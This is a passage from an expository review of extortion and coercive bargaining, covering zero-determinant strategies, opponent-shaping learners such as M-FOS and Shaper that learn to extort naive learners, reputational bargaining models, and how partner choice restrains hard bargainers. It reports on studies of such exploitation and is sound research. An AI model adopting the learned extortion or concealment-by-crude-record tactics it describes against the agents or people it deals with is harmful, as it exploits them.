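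An observer is more likely to notice extortion early in a match, so short matches would expose an extortioner more often than long ones. *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* (2017) proves that an extortioner in such games is never the first to cooperate. If the extortioner in the example opens by defecting against a victim that always cooperates, it cooperates with probability 27% in the second round, 57% in the fifth and 63% in the tenth.

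A record of both players' moves would be much more informative, because it would show the extortioner defecting in 4 rounds out of 11 against a partner that never defected. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to detect extortion from a full history of play. The method estimates how often a player cooperated after each of the four outcomes and measures how far these rates are from those of the nearest extortion strategy. For a strategy designed with an extortion factor of 3, it recovered 3.002. But if the victim always cooperates, two of the four outcomes never occur, and the method fills the gaps with the player's overall rate of cooperation. Records of play against the most compliant victims therefore contain the least evidence about how the extortioner would treat someone who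 resisted.

### How learning agents arrived at extortion

Press and Dyson derived their strategies with algebra. Ordinary reinforcement learners, known as naive learners, treat the other player as a fixed part of the environment, so they rarely find these strategies. Two naive learners usually end up defecting against each other. In opponent shaping, an agent instead learns to influence how the other player learns.

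In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) trained an agent, M-FOS, on a game of 100 successive matches. After each match, the opponent adjusted its strategy to improve its own score. M-FOS saw the strategies both players had just used, chose its own for the next match, and was rewarded for its total score over all 100 matches. It could therefore learn to sacrifice points in one match if doing so made the opponent easier to exploit later. It did not need access to the opponent's learning algorithm.

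In this study, two cooperators got −1 each, two defectors got −2 each, and a lone defector got 0 while its partner got −3. Against a naive learner, M-FOS averaged −0.51 and the learner −2.14. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating enough, then alternated between an extortion-like strategy and defection. These averages come from the better of two training methods. With the other, a genetic algorithm, M-FOS had a smaller lead, averaging −0.745 to the learner's −1.69.

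M-FOS came closest to Press and Dyson's strategy when Lu and colleagues matched it with a different opponent, one that saw M-FOS's next strategy in advance and calculated its best reply. M-FOS averaged −0.71, and its strategy approximated zero-determinant extortion. If this opponent cooperated in every round, a score of −0.71 would mean that M-FOS cooperated about 71% of the time, that the opponent earned about −1.58, and that the extortion factor was about 3. Seeing the strategy in advance gave the opponent a reason to comply, so an extorting player can benefit when its opponent knows its strategy.

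In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) simplified the method. Their agent, Shaper, is a single neural network that keeps its memory from one match to the next while its opponent learns. They trained it with evolution strategies, which make random changes to the network and move it towards the changes that score best. In a prisoner's dilemma with a finite number of rounds and the same payoffs, they compared it with other agents:

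| Agent | Its average score | Naive learner's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Shaper | −0.1 | −2.8 |
| M-FOS | −0.6 | −2.3 |
| Another naive learner | −2.0 | −2.0 |

These victims did worse than the victims of an ordinary extortion strategy, who can never earn less than they would from mutual defection. A naive learner could have guaranteed itself at least −2 by always defecting, but it was still adapting in small steps while the shaping agent moved ahead of it. Extortion in Press and Dyson's sense works on a victim that has found its best reply, while the learned agents also gained from victims that had not yet found theirs.

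Shaping sometimes helped the other player. Khan and colleagues also tested Shaper in a gridworld version of the game, in which agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins that determine how they behave when they interact. Shaper averaged 22.44 points and its partner 21.49, while two naive learners averaged 5.56 each. Shaper did this partly by collecting most of the coins early, especially the "defect" ones, which left its partner with mainly "cooperate" coins.

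Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, used a different training method based on policy gradients, which make actions more likely if they led to higher rewards. They extended the credit for each action to later matches, since an action can change what the other player learns. They also accounted for the other player learning from a batch of matches rather than one at a time. Two cooperators got 1 each, two defectors got 0, and a lone defector got 2 while its partner got −1. The learning-aware agents extorted naive learners, even when the learning-aware agents had started out always defecting. This happened both in exact calculations with simple strategies and in experiments with neural networks, where the agents first encouraged their victims to cooperate and then exploited them towards the end.

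### When extortioners meet each other

In Press and Dyson's example, two extortioners with factors above 1 can earn only 1 point each, because each demands a larger surplus than the other. But when Meulemans and colleagues let two agents that had learned to extort naive learners keep learning against each other, both became cooperative, because each agent's strategy rewarded the other for cooperating more.

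Groups that mixed naive and learning-aware agents reached cooperation, whereas groups made up only of learning-aware agents remained in mutual defection. Even in the mixed groups, the neural-network agents cooperated with other learning-aware agents but extorted the naive ones. An agent could therefore have a fairly high average rate of cooperation while extorting its naive partners.

It is less clear that two coercive bargainers would reach a fair agreement in the same way, because the Nash demand game also has equilibria in which one player takes 7 and the other 3.

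Lu and colleagues also tested their agents on Chicken, which has a similar structure. Each player swerves or goes straight. If both swerve, they get nothing. If only one goes straight, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If both go straight, each loses 100. They also tested an earlier shaping method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), in which an agent accounts for how its opponent's next learning step will change the opponent. LOLA agents tended to go straight after a single update. This earned them 0.94 against a naive learner, but two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 each because neither backed down.

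LOLA also beat M-FOS in Chicken, by 0.87 to −0.94, when M-FOS had to start from a random strategy. When M-FOS could choose its opening strategy, M-FOS won by 0.5 to −1.5. Committing early helped here, as *The Commitment Races problem* would predict, and the LOLA pair's result shows the outcome when both players commit early.

Extortion also does badly against a varied set of opponents. Knight and colleagues ran a tournament among 204 strategies, in which three standard extortion strategies each outscored their opponent in 85% to 87% of matches. Yet they ranked 200th to 202nd by total score because many of their matches ended up in mutual defection. They averaged about 1.8 points per round, compared with 2.9 for the leaders. Tit-for-tat never outscored an opponent and ranked 69th. In an earlier version of the study, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2019) also let strategies spread according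 to their scores, and only high-ranking ones survived. Players could not avoid one another in these matches, so retaliation alone was enough to make indiscriminate extortion unprofitable.

The leading strategies used extortion selectively, cooperating with strong opponents and extorting weak ones. Researchers had trained them to maximise their score, so this behaviour came from optimisation rather than from a rule for or against extortion.

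*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) shows that extortion cannot be the final outcome of evolution within one population, although it can help cooperation get started. If the two players come from separate populations, extortion can emerge in the one that evolves more slowly. Adapting slowly has the same advantage as a commitment, because the faster side has to adjust. Learned agents that are expensive to retrain might have this advantage over counterparts that adapt quickly, though none of these studies tested that.

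### Whether a victim would leave

In the standard example, a victim that cooperates fully earns 1.91 per round. It should leave if it could switch to a partner that always cooperated back, since it would then earn 3, but it should stay and keep cooperating if everyone else would defect against it, since leaving would earn it only 1.

Most populations are somewhere in between. Suppose the victim can replace the extortioner once, with a partner drawn at random, and a fraction *a* of potential partners cooperate while the rest defect. Leaving is then worth 3*a* + (1 − *a*), or 1 + 2*a*. This is more than 21/11 if *a* is above 5/11, or about 45%. For an extortion factor χ, the threshold is 5/(2 + 3χ):

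| Extortion factor | Extortioner's payoff | Victim's payoff | Cooperative partners needed for leaving to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.25 | more than 62.5% |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | more than 45% |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 | more than 29% |

An extortioner can't demand as much if it expects victims to leave. If victims have one chance to leave and 90% of potential partners cooperate, they should still stay at any extortion factor up to about 1.19, where they earn 2.8 and the extortioner earns 3.13. If they could keep searching without penalty until they found a cooperator, they would have no reason to accept any extortion.

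*Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* formalizes the opposite extreme. If all players are fully rational and opting out yields no more than mutual defection, the option to leave changes nothing, because leaving helps only if the population contains a better partner, and here a new partner would behave just like the old one.

The learned victims had even more reason to leave. The naive learner that faced M-FOS averaged −2.14, while two naive learners playing each other averaged −1.98, so switching to a partner that mostly defected would have been an improvement. But a learner would have to discover that leaving raised its score, and Shaper's victims were slow to discover that defecting would have improved on their score of −2.8. They might have been just as slow to learn to leave. In the gridworld, by contrast, Shaper's partner earned about four times what a naive learner earned against another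 naive learner, so learners that could choose their partners would probably have chosen Shaper more often.

The three studies of learned extortion show that agents can learn coercion, but none tested whether partner choice would remove it. Lu and colleagues and Khan and colleagues studied fixed pairs. Meulemans and colleagues trained some agents in groups, but the agents could not choose partners, had no public record to consult, and had to infer from a partner's play what kind of agent it was.

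*Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games* (2022) comes closer. In its evolutionary model, players can abstain from any round of a repeated game and return later. Abstaining gives a player a safe income and lets it respond to a defector without getting caught in mutual retaliation. Voluntary participation led to almost full cooperation. However, a guaranteed income is a different outside option from a new partner, and the model tracks how strategies spread through a population, not how individual learners respond to an agent trained to exploit them.

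## When a reputation for toughness pays in bargaining theory

An extortion strategy works best on a victim who believes that resisting will not change it. Economists have calculated how much a bargainer gains when the opponent holds a similar belief, and have found conditions under which the bargainer gains nothing. Most of this work builds on the model in Abreu and Gul's *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000).

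### How holding out wins concessions

Two players have a surplus of 1 to divide. Either may be a commitment type, who insists on a fixed share and accepts nothing less, or a rational player, who can lower its demand. Each knows only how likely the other is to be a commitment type. Economists call this probability the other player's reputation. Reputation in this sense is a belief about an opponent rather than a record of past conduct, though a record of never giving way could raise it.

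A rational player does best to imitate a commitment type. Once it lowers its demand, the opponent knows that it isn't committed and has reason to hold out until it gives in completely. Lowering a demand therefore amounts to conceding. Abreu and Gul prove this for almost any procedure for making offers, provided both players can make them frequently. Bargaining then becomes a war of attrition, in which each player waits for the other to concede and both lose value in the meantime.

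Suppose that both players demand 0.7 and that a deal loses about 10% of its value with each month of delay. A player who concedes gets 0.3. Waiting another month costs it about 0.03, a tenth of what it could have now, but if the opponent concedes during that month, its share rises by 0.4. The cost and the expected gain balance when the opponent's chance of conceding is 0.03/0.4, or 7.5% a month. If the chance were higher, a rational player would never concede, and if it were lower, it would concede immediately. In equilibrium, each player therefore concedes at exactly this rate. For a demand α and a discount rate *r* (the rate at which a deal loses value), the formula is:

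**concession rate = *r*(1 − α) / (2α − 1)**

Commitment types never concede, so a player looks more committed the longer it holds out. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is committed equals its initial probability of being committed divided by the probability that it would have held out this long. In the example, the probability of commitment grows by 7.5% a month. It would reach 1 after about 31 months for a player who started at 0.10, and after about 40 months for one who started at 0.05.

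Both players' reputations for toughness must reach certainty at the same time. If one player's did so first, a rational opponent would give up at that moment. The first player would see this coming and stop conceding shortly before, which contradicts the constant rate of concession.

So the weaker player, whose commitment probability starts at 0.05, has to make up the difference by conceding immediately with probability 1 − 0.05/0.10 = 0.5. If it does not concede, its commitment probability rises to 0.05/0.5 = 0.10, equal to its opponent's, and each player then waits for the other to concede.

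A rational stronger player's expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5, and a rational weaker player's is 0.3. Both figures already include losses from delay, because once the waiting begins, holding out has the same expected payoff as conceding for 0.3. The two payoffs sum to 0.8 out of a possible 1, and delay accounts for nearly all of the missing 0.2. The players never reach agreement only if both are commitment types, which has a probability of 0.005.

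The stronger player's payoff depends on how far ahead it is:

| Stronger player's commitment probability | Chance that the weaker player concedes at once | Stronger player's payoff | Weaker player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the weaker player's | 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Twice as high | 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Four times as high | 75% | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Ten times as high | 90% | 0.66 | 0.30 |

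A player without any credibility would get 0.3. The concession gain adds 0.2 in the worked case, for a total of 0.5, and can approach 0.4. An even split would also give each player 0.5, so looking tough beats it only for a player whose commitment probability is more than twice its opponent's. Two equally credible players both do worse than if they had split evenly.

The model also penalises greed, even though neither player can leave. Suppose that one player demands 0.8, the other demands 0.7, and both have a commitment probability of 0.05. Conceding to the greedier player yields only 0.2, so its opponent loses little by waiting, and the greedier player can keep it waiting by conceding at a slow rate. But a player who concedes slowly also gains credibility slowly. A formula in Levin's (2006) lecture notes on the model, *Bargaining and Reputation*, implies that the greedier player concedes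 immediately about 63% of the time. Its expected payoff is 0.3, and its opponent's is about 0.52.

Abreu and Gul also show that delay disappears as both commitment probabilities shrink towards zero at similar rates, provided commitment types make a wide enough variety of demands. The players' shares are then inversely proportional to their discount rates. Two equally patient players split evenly, while one who discounts the future at 5% a month gets two thirds against one who discounts it at 10%. Pei and Vairo (2023), in *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption*, show that delay can persist if the seller's cost is private and its possible values are far apart.

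The result changes if one player is far more likely than the other to be a commitment type. That player can get nearly all of its greediest demand from a rational opponent. A public record could create this imbalance by showing that one agent has never given way and another often has. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) ran the game in a laboratory and found that people imitate inflexible types too.

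### What an outside option changes

Neither player in Abreu and Gul's model can leave. Compte and Jehiel (2002), in *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties*, add an outside option and show that it can cancel the effect of obstinacy. If each player would rather leave than accept the other's inflexible demand, rational players on both sides reveal that they are rational as soon as they can.

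In the example, this requires each player's outside option to be worth more than 0.3. A rational player who becomes convinced that its opponent will never accept less than 0.7 then leaves, so a flexible opponent has no reason to pretend to be inflexible. Two equally patient players who can make frequent offers end up splitting about evenly. *The power of outside options in the presence of obstinate types* (2022) reports laboratory data that support the prediction that outside options make players less likely to pretend to be inflexible.

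This result requires only that a player have a better alternative, not a record of past conduct. How good the alternative has to be depends on how long it takes to reach. If a new partner would agree to an even split, and a deal still loses 10% of its value per month, leaving is better than accepting 0.3 as long as the search takes less than about five months.

Compte and Jehiel reach a similar conclusion when the outside option becomes available only later, or only to one player. Atakan and Ekmekci (2008), in *Bargaining and Reputation in Search Markets*, find that when only one player's option is better than conceding, that player never yields, so its opponent gains nothing by acting tough. The opponent yields because its own alternatives are worse than what the player offers. With demands of 0.7, the player who prefers leaving to conceding gets 0.7.

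Being able to leave therefore protects a target, but it also makes a coercive bargainer more dangerous if the bargainer has good alternatives. An agent with many willing partners can risk insisting on its terms with each of them, but a counterpart who depends on that agent can't take the same risk.

### When the alternative is another negotiation

In a market, an agent who leaves one negotiation usually starts another with someone who may be just as inflexible. Atakan and Ekmekci model this. In each period new agents enter on both sides of a market, for example buyers and sellers, and a fraction of them are commitment types. Agents are paired at random and take turns making offers. Either can accept an offer, reject it, go back to search for another partner or leave the market for a fixed payoff. Those who trade leave for good.

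Searching for another partner never becomes attractive enough in this market to deter the commitment types, because an agent who walks away from one returns to a pool that contains other commitment types and rational agents imitating them. Some rational agents therefore always accept commitment types' terms, which encourages other rational agents to demand more.

Whether a reputation for toughness helps a bargainer depends on which side of the market is scarce. Suppose that 100 buyers and 80 sellers enter each period. In a steady state, 20 buyers must leave without trading each period, and they will do so only if staying is worth no more to them than the fixed payoff for leaving. If this payoff is below 0.3, buyers do better to accept a seller's demand of 0.7 than to leave. Sellers can easily find another buyer, so they never accept a buyer's inflexible demand. Among rational agents, only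 sellers imitate commitment types, and the committed sellers' demand sets the price.

Commitment types make the unbalanced market more efficient, even though buyers get less from each match. This is probably because buyers join the queue until waiting is worth no more than leaving. If a match gives them 0.3 instead of about 0.5, fewer are willing to wait, so buyers waste less time in the queue.

For markets where equal numbers enter on both sides, Atakan and Ekmekci construct an equilibrium in which rational agents on both sides imitate commitment types, agreements take a long time, and some negotiations break down. The loss from delay and breakdown depends on how large the inflexible demands are, and it remains even when very few entrants are commitment types. In Abreu and Gul's model, by contrast, delay usually disappears as commitment types become rare.

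These agents can leave, but they know nothing about one another's past. Each starts a match assuming its partner is as likely to be a commitment type as anyone in the pool, and updates that belief only on what happens in the match. A seller who has driven away ten buyers therefore looks the same as one who has just arrived. The model shows how much being able to leave protects agents, but not whether seeing a partner's bad record would protect them further.

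Adding a record of past bargaining to this market would have less effect than one might expect, because agents leave for good once they trade. An agent who had imposed harsh terms would be gone before anyone could avoid it. The only histories left in the pool would be of failed negotiations, and an observer would have to work out which side had been unreasonable.

### One reputation in two disputes

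*Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) studies agents in the opposite position, who can see how an opponent behaves elsewhere but can bargain with no one else. A central player, C, negotiates with A and B at the same time. Each dispute is a war of attrition like Abreu and Gul's, with the same demand on both sides. C is a commitment type in both disputes or in neither, and everybody sees every concession.

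C therefore cannot be flexible with one opponent and tough with the other. If it concedes to A, B learns that C is rational, and C's commitment probability falls to zero. The weaker side concedes immediately with probability 1 minus the ratio of its commitment probability to its opponent's, so C then concedes to B with certainty. Any concession by C while both disputes are open settles both.

Suppose the demand is again 0.7, both disputes are worth 1, and the commitment probabilities are 0.20 for A, 0.10 for C and 0.05 for B. If the disputes were separate and private, C would expect 0.3 against A, where it is the weaker side, and 0.5 against B, where it is the stronger side, for a total of 0.8.

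When the disputes are public, A starts as the player most likely to be committed, and it can wait. For a while, only B might concede to C. But C now loses twice as much by waiting, because it postpones the 0.3 it could collect in each dispute. To keep C from giving up, B has to concede at 15% a month, twice the rate it would in a separate dispute.

Because B concedes faster, it also gains credibility faster when it holds out. Its commitment probability rises from 0.05 to 0.20 in about nine months, while C's rises from 0.10 to 0.20. A then starts to concede too, and from that point all three concede at the usual 7.5%.

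C loses because B no longer has to catch up at the start. In a separate dispute, B would concede to C immediately half the time. In the linked disputes it never does, so C expects 0.6 instead of 0.8. A also does worse, expecting about 0.37 instead of 0.5, because C no longer concedes to it immediately. B gets 0.3 either way.

These figures are for a rational C. An agent that really can't lower its demand loses just as much by the same arithmetic, expecting about 0.59 instead of 0.79, because it also misses B's immediate concession.

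The outcome also depends on how much is at stake with A. This table uses Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser's formulas with the same three probabilities:

| Value of the dispute with A | Who concedes at the start | C's payoff, linked (separate) | B's payoff, linked (separate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | B to C, with probability 29% | 0.57 (0.65) | 0.30 (0.30) |
| 1 | Nobody | 0.60 (0.80) | 0.30 (0.30) |
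| 3 | C to both, with probability 29% | 1.20 (1.40) | 0.42 (0.30) |

When the dispute with A is worth 3, B has to concede four times as fast as usual to keep C waiting, so the probability that B is committed reaches 0.20 in less than five months. C's probability can't catch up in that time unless it starts higher, which requires C to concede at the outset with some probability. B therefore benefits from C's larger dispute with A, even though B is the least likely of the three to be committed.

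Linking the disputes never makes C better off. It changes payoffs only if one opponent is more likely to be committed than both other players. In that case, if C is the least likely to be committed, or tied for least, C's total stays the same, that opponent loses and the other gains. C loses when its commitment probability lies between those of its opponents. This loss does not depend on commitment types being common. In the example with equal stakes, it would stay at 0.2 even if all three probabilities became tiny, as long as their ratios stayed the same.

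Three extensions leave C at a disadvantage. In the first, C negotiates with A before it negotiates with B. Expecting the later dispute changes C's incentives in the earlier one, so A has to concede faster, which builds A's credibility faster than C's. C may then have to concede at the outset even if all three players start equally credible.

In the second extension, the outsider sees only whether and when the other dispute ended in a deal. Commitment types never concede, so after any deal the outsider thinks C is less likely to be one, whichever side gave way. C may again concede immediately even if all three players start out equally credible, and A and B do better than in separate disputes.

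A record this crude would hide coercion from potential partners, since an agent that always got its way would have a perfect record. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser's result implies that the record would also make the agent look softer than it is to someone already in a dispute with it, which would make further coercion harder.

The third extension adds another opponent. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser solved one example numerically, and the central player was again worse off than in separate disputes.

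Their examples include a government that negotiates with several groups of creditors and a firm that negotiates with several unions. This seems to contradict Schelling, who argued that a union dealing with many plants can convincingly stake its reputation on a wage demand, but the two cases differ in where commitment comes from. Schelling's union becomes more committed because many plants are watching. The central player's commitment probability is fixed before the disputes begin, so an audience cannot raise it. An agent that can bind itself in response to being watched is closer to Schelling's union, while one whose copies all bargain with the same fixed policy is closer to the central player.

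### Threats that an agent could have carried out

In a war of attrition, players can only wait or concede. Ekmekci and Zhang (2021), in *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities*, let one player also threaten to force a decision, such as by going to court. A "justified" player never concedes and goes to court as soon as it has gathered its evidence, which takes an unpredictable amount of time. An "unjustified" player has no evidence but can bluff. The other side can give in or pay a cost to let the court decide. A bluffer never wins in court against a justified opponent.

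The option to threaten court action can hurt the player who has it. Holding out normally makes a player look more committed, but a player who could have gone to court months ago and still hasn't looks less likely to have any evidence. If justified players usually get their evidence quickly, the second effect outweighs the first, and the player with the option agrees to its opponent's terms immediately.

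It can also help. If bluffers go to court at a higher rate than justified players, a player who has not yet gone to court looks more likely to be justified. This happens only at intermediate levels of initial credibility.

When both sides' commitment probabilities are tiny, the option to make ultimatums never helps the player who has it. If justified players can make a wide range of demands, the surplus is divided as in Abreu and Gul's model, except that the rate at which evidence arrives replaces the player's discount rate if it is higher. Two players who both discount at 10% a month would normally split the surplus evenly. If one of them can make ultimatums and evidence arrives at a rate of 20% a month, that player's share falls to 0.1/(0.2 + 0.1), or one third. If both sides get frequent chances to go to court, neither may ever build up a reputation, and the negotiation can go on forever.

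These results depend on a court that can expose a bluff. A threatener that inflicts the harm itself does not need a court, but if it repeatedly demands payment and does nothing when targets refuse, a visible record of this should make the next target less willing to pay.

### Choosing among partners with known reputations

For reputation to restrain coercive bargainers, agents would need to be able to look up a potential partner's past and choose someone else. None of the models so far lets them do both.

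Abreu and Gul's payoffs suggest which partners an agent would choose if it could. Suppose that everyone demands 0.7 and that an agent with a commitment probability of 0.05 can see everyone else's. It expects 0.3 from a partner at 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20. It expects more only from partners less credible than itself, such as 0.5 from one at 0.025 and 0.6 from one at 0.0125. So it has a reason to seek out soft partners, as the Q-learners did when they first learned to exploit cooperators, but no reason to prefer an equally tough partner to a much tougher one. If soft partners can only handle a few negotiations at a time, the toughest agents might lose little business.

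A partner known to insist on an even split would change this by offering the agent a certain 0.5. But firm and modest partners may have trouble attracting business too, as *Searching for a Bargain* (Özyurt, 2014) shows with a model of two competing sellers. A buyer values an item at 1, and it costs the sellers nothing to supply. Both sellers post prices, and the buyer can accept one or make a lower offer and bargain with either seller. The buyer can switch sellers at very little cost, and both sellers can see its moves. Each of the three players has a small chance of being a commitment type.

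Suppose one seller posts 0.7, the other undercuts it at 0.6, and the buyer offers 0.1. In Özyurt's equilibrium, the buyer concludes that the cheaper seller is a commitment type who will never go lower, so it visits the more expensive seller first. The buyer will never pay 0.7 there, because that would leave it 0.3, while going to the cheaper seller would leave it almost 0.4. If the more expensive seller is rational, it knows this and accepts 0.1. The cheaper seller makes the sale only if its rival is also inflexible.

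Sellers therefore gain nothing by undercutting each other, and both can keep charging high prices. Özyurt finds that a range of prices, including 0 and the monopoly price, can survive in equilibrium, even with more than two sellers.

This is the closest any of these models comes to partner loss. Buyers avoid a seller they believe is inflexible, so sellers try not to look inflexible. But in this example the avoided seller has the lower price. The buyer wants a partner who will give way, so a seller who insists on a fair price is useful only as a fallback that gives the buyer leverage over another seller.

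The side that chooses its partners can also gain from looking tough. If the buyer's commitment probability is high enough, the buyer can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer to the first seller it visits, and a rational seller accepts immediately. A less credible buyer can do worse than if it could bind itself to accept the lowest posted price, because it cannot resist bargaining for a better deal.

Özyurt also considers anonymous buyers, whose arrival times, offers and time spent with each seller are hidden from the other seller. Anonymity gives the sellers even more market power, because a buyer can't strengthen its position with one seller by showing how firmly it dealt with the other. In this model, then, a visible record helps a tough buyer who can choose between sellers.

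## Simulated and reinforcement-learning agents in ultimatum games

Unlike the bargainers in these models, agents in evolutionary models and reinforcement learners can do without reasoning about what their opponents believe. Researchers have put both kinds of agent into the ultimatum game, and in one well-known model, reputation leads them to fair splits. But these agents earn their reputation by refusing to give way, so the result is not clear evidence that reputation restrains hard bargainers.

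### A reputation for refusing low offers

Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), in *Fairness versus reason in the ultimatum game*, found that fair offers evolve if proposers can get some information about the deals a responder has accepted in the past.

A simplified version with a sum of 10 shows why. Proposers can offer either 2 or 5. Greedy agents offer 2 and accept either offer, soft agents offer 5 and accept either offer, and firm agents offer 5 and reject 2. The table gives each agent's total from one match as proposer and one as responder when no agent can see another's record.

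| Agent | Against a greedy agent | Against a soft agent | Against a firm agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 10 | 13 | 5 |
| Soft | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Firm | 5 | 10 | 10 |

Firm agents never earn more than soft ones, and they earn 2 less against a greedy agent because they reject its offer. Soft agents can therefore replace them, and greedy agents then do better than the soft ones. According to the summary in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, 2020), greedy agents also came to dominate the original simulations when agents had no access to one another's records.

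Now suppose proposers can see which offers a responder has accepted, and offer the least they expect it to accept. A soft responder then gets 2 in every match and a firm one gets 5. A high threshold no longer reduces a responder's payoff, because nobody offers a firm responder 2, so firm agents spread.

Reputation can favour firmness even when proposers do not see every record. Suppose a proposer knows the responder's record with probability *w*, and otherwise makes the usual offer in the population. If the usual offer is 5, a firm responder gets 5 on average and a soft one gets 5 − 3*w*, so firmness does better even when *w* is small. If the usual offer is 2, a firm responder gets 5*w* and a soft one gets 2, so firmness does better only when *w* is above 0.4. Keeping offers high therefore takes much less information than raising them.

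Nowak and colleagues compare fairness with cooperation because both depend on reputation. But an agent in the prisoner's dilemma earns a good reputation by giving up points for its partner, while an agent in this model earns one by rejecting deals that would have left both players better off. The extra 3 points are a concession gain, and a firm responder resembles a commitment type whose toughness others can look up.

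The outcome looks fair because no responder in the two-offer game can get more than 5. If proposers could offer any amount, a responder known to reject everything below 7 could get 7, just as an agent known to demand 7 could in the Nash demand game.

Proposers in this example use records to decide how much to offer, but they cannot choose their responders. If they could, they would look for soft responders and keep 8 instead of 5. A firm responder earns 5 per match and a soft one earns 2, so the firm responder would earn less overall if it lost more than 60% of its matches because proposers avoided it. That could easily happen if a few soft responders can deal with any number of proposers. If almost every responder is firm, proposers have few alternatives and firmness keeps its advantage.

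### How a choice of partner moves splits towards equality

Other evolutionary models start from partner choice, and their basic logic concerns the responder's outside option. André and Baumard argued in 2011 that being able to choose partners is crucial for fairness to evolve. A 2016 review by Debove, Baumard and André covers evolutionary models of the ultimatum game.

Suppose two agents split 10, and a responder who rejects an offer can search for a new match, in which it is equally likely to be proposer or responder. A new match is worth 5 on average, or 4.5 if searching loses 10% of the value, so the responder rejects any offer below 4.5. If searching lost 40%, the lowest offer it accepts would fall to 3.

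This depends on the roles being interchangeable. An agent that is always a responder can only leave one proposer for another. If every proposer offers 4, leaving is worth 3.6 after the search, so a proposer can offer 3.6 without losing the responder. Once every proposer does that, leaving is worth 3.24, and offers keep falling towards zero. Being able to leave protects a responder only if it has something better to go to, as with the victims of extortion in the prisoner's dilemma.

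Responders are in a stronger position if they can compare offers. Krakovská, Hanel and Broom (2024), in *Fairness in Multi-Proposer-Multi-Responder Ultimatum Game*, analysed a game in which several proposers announce offers at the same time and each responder then picks one proposer. If two responders pick the same proposer, one of them gets the deal at random and the other gets nothing. The offer falls to zero with one proposer and many responders, competition raises it to the whole sum with many proposers and one responder, and both proposers offer half when there are two of each.

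Their formulas for two proposers and two responders can be used to calculate how many matches a hard bargainer loses. Each responder picks the lower of two offers, *s*₁, with probability (2*s*₁ − *s*₂)/(*s*₁ + *s*₂), where *s*₂ is the higher offer, and never picks it if *s*₁ is half of *s*₂ or less. The table applies this to a sum of 10 when the rival proposer offers 5.

| Proposer's offer | Share it demands | Chance that at least one responder picks it | Average payoff |
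|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 75% | 3.75 |
| 4 | 6 | 56% | 3.33 |
| 3 | 7 | 23% | 1.64 |
| 2.5 or less | 7.5 or more | 0% | 0 |

Here a proposer that demands 7 loses 69% of its matches, far more than the 28.6% that its larger share can make up for. Responders avoid the hard bargainer because the other offer is better, so no agent has to sacrifice anything to cause these losses.

The conditions are favourable, however, because responders see the demands before they choose, there are as many proposers as responders, and a fair proposer is available in every round. If both proposers demanded 7, responders would have no fair alternative, although either proposer could then earn more by offering 4. For very large groups, Krakovská and colleagues suggest 31.8% or 36.8% as estimates of the responder's "fair" share, so competition on both sides need not lead to an even split.

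### Losing links after a bad deal

In many settings an agent learns how a partner behaves only by dealing with it. *Evolution of favoritism and group fairness in a co-evolving three-person ultimatum game* (Takesue, Ozawa and Morikawa, 2016) simulates such a setting with 1,000 agents, each starting with 20 links to others. One agent offered shares to two responders, and the deal went through if at least one accepted, so the proposer could satisfy one and neglect the other. Each agent carried a tag, and a proposer could make different offers to the two responders depending on whose tag was more similar to its own.

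At each step, either one agent in a linked pair copied the other's strategy or an agent switched partners. When switching was rare, most steps involved copying, and the higher earner's strategy was more likely to be copied. An agent that switched partners cut its links with both other players in the game where it had earned least, then linked to two agents at random.

Takesue and colleagues point out that partner switching could favor either responders or proposers. Responders who get little will leave, which should encourage generous offers. But a responder who rejects an offer may get nothing and also lose its links, which should encourage low acceptance thresholds.

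When switching was rare, proposers favoured the responder with the similar tag. In one set of runs with 5% of steps given to switching, cases in which only the favoured responder accepted were 13.7 times as common as cases in which only the other did. At 40%, the ratio was 1.8. At still higher switching rates, proposers offered more to both responders, and the group divided the sum roughly equally.

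Agents that made larger offers had more links. Greedy proposers lost partners and so played fewer games. Agents with high acceptance thresholds also had fewer links when partner switching was fairly infrequent. With frequent switching this disadvantage disappeared, because offers had risen so much that thresholds rarely mattered.

Larger offers also stopped attracting more partners once the two responders' shares together exceeded two thirds. Beyond that point, an agent's worst game was probably one it had played as proposer, so responders had little reason to cut their links with proposers.

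Group fairness became harder to reach when the researchers capped the number of games an agent could play per step, because generous agents could not make full use of their extra links. Real negotiators also have limited time, so a reputation for generosity may bring them more requests than they can turn into deals.

These agents had no access to records. They cut links based on their own games and chose replacements blindly. Proposers could not see a responder's threshold either, so being firm could lose a responder partners but could not win it better offers. This makes the model a favourable case for the claim that partner choice restrains hard bargainers.

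### Fixed agents among learners

de Jong, Uyttendaele and Tuyls (2014), in *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game*, put learning agents, partner switching, reputation and inflexible agents into the same simulation. Their aim was to get learners to adopt a standard that people had chosen, so they treated inflexible agents as good examples.

Between 10 and 10,000 agents played for a sum of 10 on a scale-free network, in which most agents have few links and a few have very many. Each agent had a single number that served as both its offer and its acceptance threshold, so an agent at 4 offered 4 and rejected anything less. Some learners started near 4.5 and others near zero, while fixed agents stayed at 4.5.

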